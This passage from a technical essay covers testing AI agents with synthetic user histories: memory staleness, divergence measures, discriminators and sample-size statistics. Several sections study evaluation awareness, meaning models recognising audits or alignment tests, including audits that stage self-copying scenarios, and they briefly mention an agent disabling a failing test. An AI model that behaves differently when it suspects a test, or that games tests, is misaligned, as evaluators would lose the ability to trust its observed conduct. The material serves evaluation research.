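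Generated people can also be too consistent in their manner. For *REALTALK*, Lee, Maharana and colleagues (2025) had ten people chat with each other for about three weeks, each with two partners. They compared these chats with LoCoMo, a set of long conversations in which models play both speakers. The real speakers showed a wider range of emotions and differed more from one another, while the models were overly empathetic. Some participants seemed much the same with both partners, but others changed noticeably.

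Lee and colleagues measured emotional style rather than conflicting facts, and their participants were talking to people rather than to an AI, but a similar difference could affect memory stores. Someone who wants blunt answers about code may want gentle ones about a family argument, and the software may record both preferences without their contexts. A generator that starts from one fixed profile is unlikely to produce many of these conflicting pairs. It would also produce users who are too similar to each other, so the tester should compare how much the number of conflicts varies across stores, as well as the average.

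### Recognising an outdated note is not enough

A synthetic memory store with as many stale entries as a real one may still affect a model differently. Chao and colleagues built STALE to test what models do with outdated information, using 400 scenarios that each contain one planted conflict in a history of up to 150,000 tokens. The later statement never openly corrects the earlier one. In half of the scenarios, both statements concern the same fact, as when a user who lived in Seattle sets up utilities in a Portland apartment. In the other half, a change to one fact makes another out of date, as with the cyclist's broken leg.

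The researchers asked three kinds of question about each scenario. For the cyclist, these would be whether the user still cycles to work, what commute to plan for this week, and how to maintain the bike that the user rides every day. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the general models they tested:

| Question | Same fact | Knock-on effect |
|---|---|---|
| Asks whether the old fact still holds | 92% | 69% |
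| Needs the new fact but mentions neither | 71% | 55% |
| Takes the old fact for granted | 30% | 14% |

The first question specifies which fact to check. The second requires the model to recognise unprompted that a fact about the user's health limits the advice it should give. The third pushes the model towards the wrong answer. Newer models may do better, but the distinction will still matter because few real users ask an assistant whether its notes are up to date.

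The effect of a stale entry depends on the next request. A tester who starts the new model from the end of a synthetic history should therefore check how often the next request involves a stale entry, and how often it is worded as if the old fact were still true. If these frequencies differ, two sets of histories with the same share of stale entries could give very different failure rates. STALE can't supply the frequencies because every scenario has exactly one planted conflict, and the builders filtered the surrounding conversations to remove anything else that might change the fact in question.

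The memory software also affects the result. LightMem, one of the systems in the study, compares each new piece of information with the most similar entries in its store. These entries included the outdated one in 60.5% of cases, but LightMem marked only 3.3% of those outdated entries for an update. The old and new facts then stayed in the store together. Chao and colleagues also built a prototype that decides, whenever new information arrives, whether related entries are still valid. With the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, the prototype raised overall accuracy from 8.7% to 68.0%.

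### Writing the file or running the software

A tester can write a synthetic memory file directly, or run the product's own memory software over the synthetic history and keep whatever it stores. The two methods give different files even when the history is the same.

Whoever writes the file usually knows the persona's true situation, so the notes tend to be correct and current, apart from planted errors. The software has only the conversation, so it leaves things out, misreads remarks and keeps old values. The tester has to reproduce those faults because the agent will read the result.

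Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) give an example of such a fault in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*. An assistant offers to decline future sales pitches without checking with the user first. The user accepts in one version of the history and ignores the offer in the other. Memory software can store the same standing instruction in both cases. Few people writing a memory file by hand would think to record an ignored offer as the user's wish.

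Chen and colleagues ran several memory systems over synthetic histories of 18 sessions and traced where the systems lost information about what the user had agreed to. This information includes whether the user accepted or later revised an arrangement, and in which situations it applies. Mem0 and LangMem lost much of it while writing their notes. Losing a revision can leave a stale entry, and losing the record of when a preference applies can create an apparent contradiction. In tests of two complete agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, stored memories also made ignored proposals look like the user's instructions.

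These faults can change a model's behaviour. In one experiment, the researchers gave a Qwen model with Mem0 the text of the assistant's earlier proposals, without saying whether the user had accepted them. The share of proposals the user had ignored that the model carried out anyway rose from 26% to 53%.

Even careful notes leave out a lot of useful information. Lee and colleagues asked GPT-4o questions that required combining several of the participants' chats. It answered 52% correctly when given the full conversation, but 27% when given a list of key events that people had written down. A tester who fills a memory file with everything that later turns out to matter therefore gives the agent an advantage it wouldn't have in real use.

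A result from running the software is specific to the version used. Chen and colleagues describe Mem0 as adding, updating or deleting entries when it reconciles new facts with old ones. Mem0's *memory evaluation* page now describes an extraction step that only adds facts, and time information that affects which facts a later search returns. If nothing else removes old facts, the store's stale share follows the formula without removal, and the search has to keep outdated entries from reaching the model. The tester should then check both what the store contains and what the search returns.

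Using the real software also doesn't make up for an unrealistic conversation. Memora requires three models to confirm that each conversation clearly expresses the intended change and adds no other information. Software will probably extract facts from such text more accurately than from a real user's half-finished remarks, so the resulting store could still have fewer errors than a real one. Some of its notes may also depend on earlier notes, which is another reason to process the history session by session rather than all at once.

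Finally, the tester can check whether the files match their histories. A judge measures the share of notes in each file that its own history supports, then does the same with a history picked at random from the same set. The share should be much higher with the file's own history, and the gap should be about the same in the real and synthetic sets. In Dash and colleagues' data, 91% of notes were at least a logical inference from the user's history. If the histories support 100% of the notes in a synthetic set, somebody probably wrote or cleaned the files with access to the answers.

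## Can a discriminator tell synthetic histories from real ones?

A synthetic set can pass every check described so far and still be easy to recognise. Its session lengths, corrections and stale notes may have the right distributions while every simulated user writes flawless sentences, which none of the checks cover. Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) point out in *ConvApparel*, a dataset and set of tests for simulated shoppers, that such flaws are hard to define with hand-written rules. Testers can instead compare whole histories, either by sorting them into groups and comparing how common each group is in the real and synthetic sets, or by using a discriminator, a model that tries to tell the sets apart.

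### Sorting histories into groups

The grouping method has four steps:

1. Compute an embedding of each history, or of a description of it.
2. Pool the embeddings from both sets and let a clustering algorithm divide them into groups of similar histories, called clusters.
3. For each cluster *c*, compute *P*(*c*), the share of real histories that fall in it, and *Q*(*c*), the share of synthetic ones.
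4. Measure how far *P* and *Q* diverge.

Three measures are common for the last step:

forward Kullback–Leibler divergence = Σ *P*(*c*) ln(*P*(*c*)/*Q*(*c*))

backward Kullback–Leibler divergence = Σ *Q*(*c*) ln(*Q*(*c*)/*P*(*c*))

Jensen–Shannon divergence = ½ Σ *P*(*c*) ln(*P*(*c*)/*M*(*c*)) + ½ Σ *Q*(*c*) ln(*Q*(*c*)/*M*(*c*))

where *M*(*c*) is the average of *P*(*c*) and *Q*(*c*). All three are zero when the shares are identical. The Jensen–Shannon divergence never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69, but the other two have no maximum.

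An invented example with three clusters shows how they differ. Set A has almost none of the histories with many corrections. Set B has far too many histories in which the user thanks the agent at every turn:

| | Real | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm histories | 69% | 98% | 49% |
| Many corrections | 30% | 1% | 21% |
| Constant thanks | 1% | 1% | 30% |
| Forward divergence | – | 0.78 | 0.31 |
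| Backward divergence | – | 0.31 | 0.78 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | – | 0.098 | 0.098 |

The forward divergence rises sharply when the synthetic set lacks something common in real use, and only slightly when it contains something invented. The backward divergence does the reverse. The Jensen–Shannon divergence rises with both faults, so it can't show which one is present. Set A is the worse choice for testing an agent that misbehaves after many corrections, but a tester who looked only at the last row would have no reason to prefer either set.

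If a cluster contains real histories but no synthetic ones, the forward divergence is infinite. Testers avoid this by adding a small amount to every share, but the result then depends on how much they add. All three measures are also unaffected by differences inside a cluster. If real users' corrections are curt and synthetic ones are polite, but both fall in the same cluster, the shares can still match perfectly.

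### Twenty-four simulated users

The largest comparison of this kind is by Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*. They took 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations with real users from WildChat and had a model extract the user's goal from each. They gave these goals to 24 user simulators, which all talked to the same assistant.

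They did not embed the conversations directly. A model first described each user's behaviour on six points, including how the user made requests, reacted to answers, gave background and phrased messages. The researchers embedded these descriptions and sorted them into 500 clusters. For a baseline, they paired each real conversation with another WildChat conversation that had a similar goal, and compared the two real sets. These are some of the Jensen–Shannon divergences:

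| | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Real users against other real users | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| UserLM-8b | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.608 | 0.660 |

The best simulator on coding was almost nine times as far from real users as real users were from each other. UserLM-8b was the closest simulator to real users on writing, but its training data overlaps with the conversations in this test.

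The first row is the noise floor, which depends on what the tester compares. When Mehri and colleagues compared only one of the six points, a standard classification of what each message does (such as informing or requesting), the real-to-real value on coding was 0.321. A value of 0.35 would be a large gap on the full descriptions but close to the noise floor on that one point.

The clusters also show which habits the simulators get wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected solutions and asked for alternatives as real coders do, but it rarely gave terse orders like theirs, and it added greetings, farewells and thanks. Many simulators shared such habits, and 30% of the comparisons between two simulators gave a divergence below 0.10. Using several models to write the histories therefore helps only if they behave differently. Choosing at random between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 for each coding conversation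 lowered the divergence to 0.226. Mixing gemma-4-31B with Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 0.346, worse than gemma alone at 0.297.

When Mehri and colleagues embedded the raw coding conversations instead of the descriptions, every simulator looked close to real users, with values from 0.04 to 0.17 rather than 0.25 to 0.61. They attribute this to shared words and subjects, since each simulated conversation pursued the goal of a real one. The ranking also changed, and UserLM-8b fell from seventh of the 24 with descriptions to last with raw text. The effect was weaker for writing conversations, where values ranged from 0.28 to 0.43 with raw text and from 0.41 to 0.66 with descriptions.

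A tester with coding-agent histories could easily make the same mistake. Embeddings of the raw logs would probably reflect the programming language and the repository more than anything the user did, so synthetic histories about the right repositories would seem realistic. With 500 real and 500 synthetic histories, 500 clusters would be far too many. The average cluster would hold two histories, so even two random samples of real histories would appear to differ widely.

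**Kernel two-sample tests** avoid clusters altogether. A kernel is a function that gives the similarity of two histories, for instance a number that falls from 1 towards 0 as their embeddings move apart. The test statistic, called the squared maximum mean discrepancy, is

average similarity of two real histories + average similarity of two synthetic ones − 2 × average similarity of a real and a synthetic one

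If the two sets come from the same distribution, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. If histories resemble others from their own set more than those from the other set, the result is positive. A permutation test shows how large a value could arise by chance. The choice of kernel matters as much as the choice of clusters above. If similarity falls off very slowly with distance, the test detects little beyond a difference between the two sets' means, and if it falls off very fast, almost every pair has a similarity near zero. The statistic also doesn't show how the two sets differ.

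### From accuracy to distance

A discriminator's accuracy has a precise meaning in terms of the total variation distance. With *p*(*h*) and *q*(*h*) again standing for the shares of history *h* in real use and in the synthetic distribution, the distance is

*D* = ½ Σ |*p*(*h*) − *q*(*h*)|

The total variation distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no history in common. It also equals the largest difference between the shares that the two distributions assign to the same collection of histories. In the example with three clusters, each synthetic set is 0.29 from the real set, because 29% of its histories would have to move to another cluster for the two sets to match.

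Suppose a tester shows a discriminator equal numbers of real and synthetic histories, and let *A* be the collection of all histories that it labels synthetic. It is right about the share *q*(*A*) of the synthetic histories and the share 1 − *p*(*A*) of the real ones, so its accuracy is

*a* = ½ *q*(*A*) + ½ (1 − *p*(*A*)) = ½ + ½ (*q*(*A*) − *p*(*A*))

The difference in the last bracket can't be larger than *D*. Therefore

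*D* ≥ 2*a* − 1

The discriminator's accuracy has to be measured on held-out histories (ones not used in training), because it can memorise its training examples.

Mehri and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the embedded descriptions for each simulator. Its held-out accuracy ranged from 90.9% to 99.6%, so the distances were at least 0.82 to 0.99. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on coding, the accuracy was 96.4% and the distance at least 0.93. That distance implies a Jensen–Shannon divergence of at least 0.54 in natural logarithms, more than twice the 0.246 from the clusters. Reducing the embeddings to cluster shares therefore removed most of the difference between Gemini 3.1 Pro and real users.

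The error in an estimated rate of misbehaviour also can't exceed the distance *D*, because the probability of misbehaviour after any history lies between 0 and 1. If *D* were 0.03, the estimated rate of any behaviour would be within 3 percentage points of the true rate. But a discriminator gives only a lower bound on *D*, and this guarantee needs an upper bound.

### A discriminator at chance sets no upper limit

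An accuracy of 50% implies only that *D* is at least 0, which is true of any two sets. Suppose the synthetic histories are perfect except that the model made up the commit identifiers. Git, the program that records versions of the code, computes each identifier from the content of the commit, so the invented ones will almost certainly not match the repository. A discriminator that reads only the text cannot detect this and scores 50%, but a short program that recomputes the identifiers scores 100%, so *D* is actually 1.

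Only the best possible discriminator reaches an accuracy of ½ + ½*D*, and a tester can't know whether they have it. Theirs may have had too few training examples, read only the beginning of each history, or never compared the transcript with the files. A tester can check for such weaknesses by planting a known fault, for example by deleting every interruption from a copy of some real histories, and seeing whether the discriminator can learn to detect it. If it can't, its failure to tell synthetic histories from real ones is very weak evidence that the two are alike.

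A discriminator can also reach high accuracy for reasons that have nothing to do with how people use the agent. Public datasets replace names and passwords with placeholders, so the discriminator may identify the real histories from the placeholders alone. Running the same clean-up program on both sets removes this clue, unless the invented names are a kind the program doesn't recognise. All histories from the same repository should also go into either the training set or the held-out set, because otherwise the discriminator can score well by memorising repositories.

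### Good averages, easy detection

In *ConvApparel*, a trained discriminator detected differences between human and simulated conversations that chosen statistics had largely missed. Meshi, Balog and colleagues collected 4,146 conversations between 897 paid participants and an AI shopping assistant. They built three simulated shoppers: one followed written instructions, one received three similar human conversations as examples at each turn, and one was a Gemini model fine-tuned on the human conversations. For the discriminator, they fine-tuned another model on human and simulated conversations to estimate the probability that a conversation came from a human.

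Meshi and Goldman (2026), in a shorter account of *ConvApparel*, report that the two simulators that used human data came close to real shoppers in how much they wrote and how often they accepted a recommendation. Statistical tests still found differences, and the discriminator recognised nearly all the simulated conversations. Even the fine-tuned simulator was detectable by its perfect grammar and overly predictable turn-taking.

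*Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?* (Wu and Khatua) suggests why detection is so easy. It compared real replies to Reddit posts with replies from GPT-4o-mini, using a separate small model, Qwen3-8B, to compute how probable each word fragment was. GPT-4o-mini's replies fell in the same narrow, high-probability range as Qwen's own, while the human replies were less probable and much more spread out. If coding histories behave the same way, a single probability score per history could separate many synthetic histories from real ones, and using a different model to write the user messages would not make the synthetic ones much harder to detect.

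A model wrote most of the text in a real coding-agent history, so this clue applies mainly to the user's messages. A tester could compute the average probability for these messages alone and compare its whole distribution in the real and synthetic sets. It makes sense to generate the agent's side of the synthetic histories with the same model that produced it in the real ones. Otherwise, a discriminator could learn to tell the two models apart, which would reveal little about how realistic the synthetic user is.

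An easily detected simulator can still be useful for testing an assistant if it reacts to a bad one as people do. Meshi, Balog and colleagues sent some participants to a deliberately bad assistant, which misread keywords and dwelt on trivia. Reported frustration averaged 0.16 with the bad assistant and 0.06 with the good one. They then tested simulators that had learned only from conversations with the good assistant on the bad one. The instructed simulator stayed polite and patient. The two that used human data were detectable by their grammar, but they expressed more frustration and rejected more recommendations, as the participants had.

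### Real and simulated tool results in pairs

Agent histories also contain tool results, which a model writing a synthetic history has to invent. Williams and colleagues tested whether invented results can pass as real. They took real coding sessions by OpenAI employees and had a newer model continue from the last request, while GPT-5.4 simulated the results of its tool calls. Another copy of GPT-5.4, acting as the discriminator, received the shared beginning and two endings in random order, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one.

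The win rate is the share of pairs in which the discriminator picked the simulated ending, and guessing would produce a rate of 50%. Without extra help, the simulator's win rate was 11.6%. It rose to 49.5% when the researchers gave the simulator the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a searchable collection of past tool calls with their results, and read-only access to network services.

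Pairs need a different formula, because a discriminator that can compare two histories has an easier task. The most favourable case for it is one in which a share *D* of each set is unmistakable and the rest of the two sets is identical. It then has to guess only when both histories come from the identical part, which happens with probability (1 − *D*)², and half of those guesses are right. Its accuracy is at most 1 − (1 − *D*)²/2, so an observed accuracy *a* implies

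*D* ≥ 1 − √(2(1 − *a*))

A win rate of 11.6% means an accuracy of 88.4%, so the distance is at least 0.52. At a win rate of 49.5%, the lower limit is less than 0.01.

The second figure doesn't prove that the simulated results were nearly perfect. The researchers alternated between improving the simulator's instructions and the discriminator's over eight rounds, which made the test harder to pass, but they used the same model for both roles, and it may have overlooked the same things in each. The experiment also covered only the last turn of a real session, whereas someone who writes a history from scratch has no original session to copy results from. The code itself is probably the easiest of the four aids to adopt, because the simulator can run a command in a copy of the repository and return the real result.

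### When the judge prefers the synthetic version

A discriminator sometimes picks the synthetic text as the human-written one in more than half of pairs. In *TRACER*, a paper on choosing which tools to show an agent, Kher, DK and colleagues (2026) generated customer-service conversations to enlarge a benchmark. When they asked a model to compare the language of these conversations with that of existing ones, it picked the synthetic conversation as the human-written one in 57.0% of the retail pairs and 68.9% of the telecom pairs.

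If a judge picks the wrong side 68.9% of the time, reversing its answers gives an accuracy of at least 68.9%, so the synthetic and real conversations differ by at least 0.21. The result doesn't show that the synthetic conversations were more realistic than the real ones, because the judge detected a difference but mislabeled which set was real.

Such a result may mean that the judge has a false idea of how people write. But three people who did the same comparison also preferred the synthetic conversations, in 40 of the 59 pairs that they could decide. The retail conversations used as real examples came from AI agents' runs of the benchmark, and Kher and colleagues note that these often read as if a model had generated them, with long lists of requests and standard assistant phrases. So the judge may have been biased, the reference conversations may have been unrealistic, or both. Win rates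 are meaningful only if the conversations treated as real come from actual use.

Judges that disagree about the same conversations provide more direct evidence of bias. *MIRRORBENCH* (Hathidara, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people from four public datasets. When GPT-4o simulated the user, the judges GPT-5 and GPT-4o itself preferred the simulation to the human, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet had no clear preference or favoured the human.

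Hathidara and colleagues suggest using several judges and showing each of them a conversation paired with itself. A fair judge should pick each copy half the time, so this test reveals a preference for whichever conversation comes first. It can't reveal a preference for polished writing, because both copies are equally polished. A trained discriminator is less likely to be misled by polish, since its labelled examples teach it which style belongs to which set. Meshi, Balog and colleagues found that models without such training often perform poorly at recognising simulated conversations, so an untrained judge's failure to spot synthetic histories isn't good evidence that they are realistic.

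### A model's own suspicion as a discriminator

A model that tries to tell whether it is being tested is also a discriminator. Williams and colleagues showed complete records of GPT-5.2's work to separate copies of the model and asked whether each record came from ordinary use or from an evaluation. The copies flagged 5.4% of production conversations as tests, and 98.9% to 100% of records from traditional tests, depending on the group. By the same argument as before, the difference between two flag rates is a lower limit on the distance, so traditional tests are at least 0.93 away from production.

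The clues were mostly obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py. Many of the false alarms in production came from people who really were testing the model's abilities or wanted help with schoolwork.

The detector flagged replayed conversations, in which the model writes a new final reply to a real conversation, about as often as production conversations. This is good evidence that replays avoid the usual signs of a test, but weaker evidence that they are indistinguishable from production. Each replay is real up to the last user message, so most of what the detector reads is genuine. The detector was also looking only for signs of a test, and replays could differ from production in other ways. For example, if every replayed tool result had an unusual date format, the detector might not connect this with testing, and the flag rates would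 be equal. A discriminator that had to separate replays from production in mixed pairs could use the date format, so its failure would be stronger evidence that the two are indistinguishable.

A monitor that read GPT-5.2's reasoning found explicit, unprompted suspicion of an alignment test in 0.018% of production conversations and in 1.2% to 26.8% of the records from alignment tests. These rates are far below the detection rates Williams and colleagues found when they asked models directly.

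### More realistic audits, still easy to recognise

*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, September 2026) shows how large that gap can be. The study measured the realism of audits run with Petri, in which an auditor model plays the user. A copy of the audited model compared one audit with one real conversation, from WildChat or Claude Code, and chose the more realistic one.

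Their main technique, critique refinement, spends extra computation on each step of the audit:

1. The auditor drafts its next message or tool result.
2. A copy of the audited model criticises the draft and suggests how to make it more like real use.
3. The auditor revises the draft, and another copy of the audited model chooses between the old and new versions.
4. Four such chains run side by side with two revisions each, and the winning version from a knockout among them goes into the audit.

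The audits became more realistic by this measure but remained far from 50%:

| Audited model | Win rate, ordinary audit | Win rate, critique refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |

GPT-5.5 hardly ever voiced suspicion during the audits, but it picked out even the improved ones in about 94% of pairs. A tester who relied only on voiced suspicion would have judged the audits realistic. Ahlqvist and colleagues treat voiced suspicion as a lower limit on how aware a model is of being tested. They treat the paired result as probably closer to an upper limit, because a model that can spot a test when asked may not be considering the possibility unprompted.

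For coding tasks, another method was to run the audited model inside the real program that developers use, such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, so that its instructions and tool definitions were genuine. This raised Sonnet 4.6's win rate from 9% to 21% and GPT-5.5's from 0.1% to 3%. Adding critique refinement brought GPT-5.5 to 9%. A tester writing histories for a coding agent can likewise take the system prompt, tool definitions and automatic reminders from the product itself.

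Part of the remaining gap comes from the subject of the audits. Many of them stage a dramatic situation, such as a chance for the model to copy itself to another computer, which looks less normal than an ordinary conversation about code. For a fairer comparison, Ahlqvist and colleagues took the first message from 50 real Claude Code sessions, had the auditor recreate the rest, and paired each recreation with its original. With the better of the two techniques, the win rate for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 was still below 20%. The invented environment was enough to distinguish the audits from real sessions even when the task was real. Matching pairs by task would also suit the tester with 500 histories, who wants to detect unrealistic behaviour and already knows whether the mix of tasks is right.

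Pushing for realism made the audits follow their original purpose less closely. A judge's score for this fell from 0.88 to 0.73 out of 1 for GPT-5.5. The model's suggestions often steered the auditor away from the situation it was supposed to create. Similarly, a history written to contain many contradictions could lose them if the writer keeps revising it until a discriminator accepts it as real.

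Choosing histories by their realism scores also inflates those scores. In another experiment, Ahlqvist and colleagues let the auditor try several versions of each audit and selected the most realistic. With Sonnet 4.6, the selected versions won 25.8% of the comparisons used to select them, but 17.6% of held-out comparisons. Ordinary audits won 8.9%, so about half of the apparent gain was real. With Opus 4.8, the selected versions' win rate fell from 4.6% to 1.6% on held-out comparisons, slightly below the 2.0% for ordinary audits. A tester who rewrites histories until a discriminator stops recognising them should therefore take the final measurement with a new discriminator and with real histories that weren't used in the rewriting.

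## How many histories are needed, and what does a pass show?

A synthetic set can pass a check because it is realistic, or because the tester had too few histories to notice that it isn't. A result of "no significant difference" is consistent with either explanation.

### Why "no difference found" is weak evidence

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which uses the largest gap between two cumulative curves, shows how much depends on sample size. With *n* histories on each side, the gap has to exceed about 1.36 × √(2/*n*) to be significant at the 5% level:

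| Histories per side | Critical gap |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.19 |
| 500 | 0.086 |
| 1,000 | 0.061 |
| 10,000 | 0.019 |

As an invented example, suppose 30% of real histories have more than 50 turns, but only 20% of synthetic ones do. With 100 histories in each set, the observed gap at 50 turns would exceed the 0.19 threshold only about 7% of the time, so this serious shortage of long histories would usually go unnoticed. With 10,000 in each set, a synthetic set with 27% long histories instead of 30% would fail at least 95% of the time, although such a small shortage would rarely matter.

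No generated set matches real use exactly, so an ordinary test will always find a difference if the sample is large enough. A tester who wants a pass can get one by using fewer histories. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (Liu and Gandy, 2026) gives both problems as reasons not to use ordinary tests to show that two distributions are alike.

In *SWE-Together*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 109 coding tasks from recorded sessions, with a model playing the user. Four annotators compared real and simulated sessions in pairs and mistook the simulated user for the real one in 46% of 312 judgments (95% confidence interval 40.5% to 51.6%). Because the interval includes 50%, Wu, Zhao and colleagues conclude that people generally can't tell the two apart. But the interval also includes 41%, so the result doesn't rule out that people identify the real user 59% of the time.

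### Showing that a difference is small

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof by requiring the tester to show that the true difference is smaller than a margin fixed in advance. The margin is the largest difference that would be tolerable. As Knopov and Shvai (2026) explain in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, the usual method is to run two one-sided tests, one against each end of the margin. At the 5% level, this is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin.

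Suppose 30% of the real histories in a sample contain many corrections and 27% of the synthetic ones do. The conclusion depends on the number of histories:

| Histories per side | 90% interval for the gap, in points | Ordinary test | Within 5 points? | Within 10 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −7.5 to 13.5 | No difference found | Not shown | Not shown |
| 500 | −1.7 to 7.7 | No difference found | Not shown | Shown |
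| 10,000 | 2.0 to 4.0 | Difference found | Shown | Shown |

In the last row, the sets are detectably different and still close enough for either margin.

The same reasoning gives the number of histories a tester needs. If the true share is *p* in both sets and the margin is *δ*, an 80% chance of passing takes about

*n* = 17 × *p*(1 − *p*) / *δ*²

histories on each side. For a share of 30%, that is 360 histories for a margin of 10 points, 1,440 for 5 points and 9,000 for 2 points. With 500 a side, even a perfect synthetic set would meet a 5-point margin only about 6% of the time. The smallest margin it would meet 80% of the time is 8.5 points.

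Knopov and Shvai calculated these odds for an experiment Knopov had already run, which compared two ways of training a model, using two training runs for each. The two methods' scores differed by less than 0.006, but the test failed to show that they were equivalent within 0.01. Even if the methods were equally good, a test with two runs per method would have shown equivalence only about 3% of the time, and an 80% chance would have required 12 runs per method.

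The margin should come from the behaviour under test. In the opening section's invented example, the agent switches off a failing test after 10% of histories with many corrections and 1% of the others. An error of 5 points in the share of histories with many corrections would move the estimated rate by 0.05 × 9 = 0.45 points. If the tester can accept an error of half a point, the margin is about 5.5 points. In practice, the tester knows only roughly how strongly a feature affects behaviour, so the margin is a judgment too, and the report should explain it.

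Liu and Gandy extend equivalence testing to whole distributions, using the kernel distance from the previous section. A version based on a normal approximation can declare equivalence too often when the margin is small. Their bootstrap version, which resamples the data many times to estimate the uncertainty, controls that error better but misses true equivalence more often. They also propose deriving the margin from the smallest difference the test can handle with a chosen power. This is convenient, but the margin then depends on sample size and may be far too wide for the behaviour the tester cares about.

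Two distributions can also be close on one measure but far apart on another. If every synthetic session has an even number of turns, the real and synthetic cumulative curves for session length can nearly coincide even though about half of the real sessions have lengths that never occur in the synthetic set. *Similarity of samples and trimming* (2012) gives a case in which the curves are at most 0.1 apart but the total variation distance is 0.2. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test with a tolerance of 0.1 did not detect the difference, even in large samples.

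### Measuring the noise floor

Some measures, such as a divergence between clusters, have no natural scale, so it is hard to choose a tolerable margin. A noise floor provides a scale. To estimate it, the tester splits the real histories into two random halves, computes the measure between them, and repeats this a few hundred times. Mehri and colleagues' comparison of real users with other real users served the same purpose.

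All of one person's histories should go into the same half. Otherwise the halves share people and look more alike than two independent groups of users would, which makes the floor too low.

The synthetic-to-real comparison and the floor must also use the same sample sizes. Two halves of 250 histories each have an average Kolmogorov–Smirnov gap of about 0.078 by chance, compared with 0.055 for two sets of 500. A test that measured the gap between all 500 synthetic and all 500 real histories, then judged it against a floor from halves, would be too lenient. A fair comparison with that floor uses 250 synthetic and 250 real histories.

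A synthetic set can also be close enough to the real one to suggest copying. *Holdout-Based Fidelity and Privacy Assessment of Mixed-Type Synthetic Data* (2021) compares synthetic tables with their training data, using real records withheld from the generator as the reference. One of the two best of seven generators produced data that was systematically closer to the training data than the withheld records were. A model that writes histories from real examples could do the same by paraphrasing them, and the set would then represent those users better than others.

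The noise floor is the smallest difference the tester can detect with the data, and the margin is the largest difference allowed for a pass. If the floor is above the margin, the tester needs more real histories.

### A thousand histories from a hundred people

All of these calculations assume that the histories are independent, but one person's histories tend to resemble each other. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, describes the standard correction for texts by the same author. If each person contributes *B* texts, the variance of an average grows by the design effect

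1 + *ρ*(*B* − 1)

where *ρ* is the share of the total variance that lies between people. For 1,000 histories from 100 users with *ρ* = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 0.3 × 9 = 3.7, so they are worth about 1,000/3.7 = 270 independent histories.

Collecting more histories from the same people soon stops helping. However many histories each contributes, 100 users give no more information than 100/0.3 = 333 independent histories, so 500 histories from 500 different users are better than any number from the same 100.

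Heavy users make the problem worse. Suppose 500 histories come from 100 people, ten of whom contribute 41 each and the rest one each. Using the average of five per person gives an effective sample of 227. The exact calculation replaces *B* with the average size of the group that a randomly chosen history belongs to, which is 33.8 here, and the effective sample falls to 46. Reference samples of long histories are especially likely to have this problem because long histories tend to come from heavy users. Synthetic histories can be dependent too, for example if a model wrote 500 of them from 25 personas.

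*SWE-Together* has the same problem on a smaller scale. Its 312 judgments cover 52 tasks, six per task, but its confidence interval is about as wide as 312 independent judgments would give. If judgments on the same task had a correlation of just 0.1, the 312 would be equivalent to about 208 independent judgments.

A permutation test should therefore move whole users between groups, and a bootstrap should resample whole users. Anglin also tried resampling the texts within each selected person. With 20 people and about 30 texts each, 95% confidence intervals contained the true value 94.7% of the time with this extra step and 91.7% without it. With only about three texts per person, the extra step made the intervals wider than necessary.

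### Twenty checks at once

If a tester runs 20 independent checks at the 5% level on a perfect synthetic set, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of checks. With 500 real and 500 synthetic histories, this raises the Kolmogorov–Smirnov gap at which a set fails from 0.086 to about 0.116, so fewer realistic sets fail but more unrealistic ones pass.

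Because real features overlap (a history with many turns usually has many tool calls as well), dividing the significance threshold by 20 overcorrects. It is better to compute all 20 differences after each shuffle of the users, put them on a common scale and record the largest. An observed difference then counts as significant only if it exceeds nearly all of these maxima.

Equivalence tests have the opposite problem. A tester who requires all 20 features to pass doesn't need to correct for multiple tests, because a feature outside its margin has at most a 5% chance of passing. The two one-sided tests within each check need no correction either, as *Multiple testing* (2026) explains, because the true difference can't lie beyond both ends of the margin. But a perfect set may well fail. If it has an 80% chance of passing on each of 20 independent features, it passes on all of them only about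 1% of the time. To have an 80% chance overall, it would need a chance of almost 99% on each.

It is therefore better to choose a few main features in advance, based on how much they are likely to affect the behaviour, and to treat the rest as clues to what might be wrong.

### Patterns too rare to appear

If a pattern appears in none of 500 independent histories, its true rate could still be about 0.6%. At that rate, the chance of seeing no cases is about 5%. This 95% upper limit is roughly 3/*n*, where *n* should be the effective sample size. If the 500 histories are worth only 135 independent ones, the limit rises to about 2.2%.

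Rare patterns are also hard to compare. If five real histories contain a deleted database and no synthetic ones do, the difference is not quite significant at the 5% level (*p* ≈ 0.06), so a synthetic set may pass even if it lacks the most important event in the data.

Kaur shows that a clean result provides little evidence about rare failures. With 520 independent prompts, seeing no failures is 0.77 times as likely at a true failure rate of 0.1% as at 0.05%, so a clean result barely helps distinguish the two rates. Bringing the chance of seeing no failures below 5% takes 299 prompts if the true rate is 1%, and about 3,000 if it is 0.1%.

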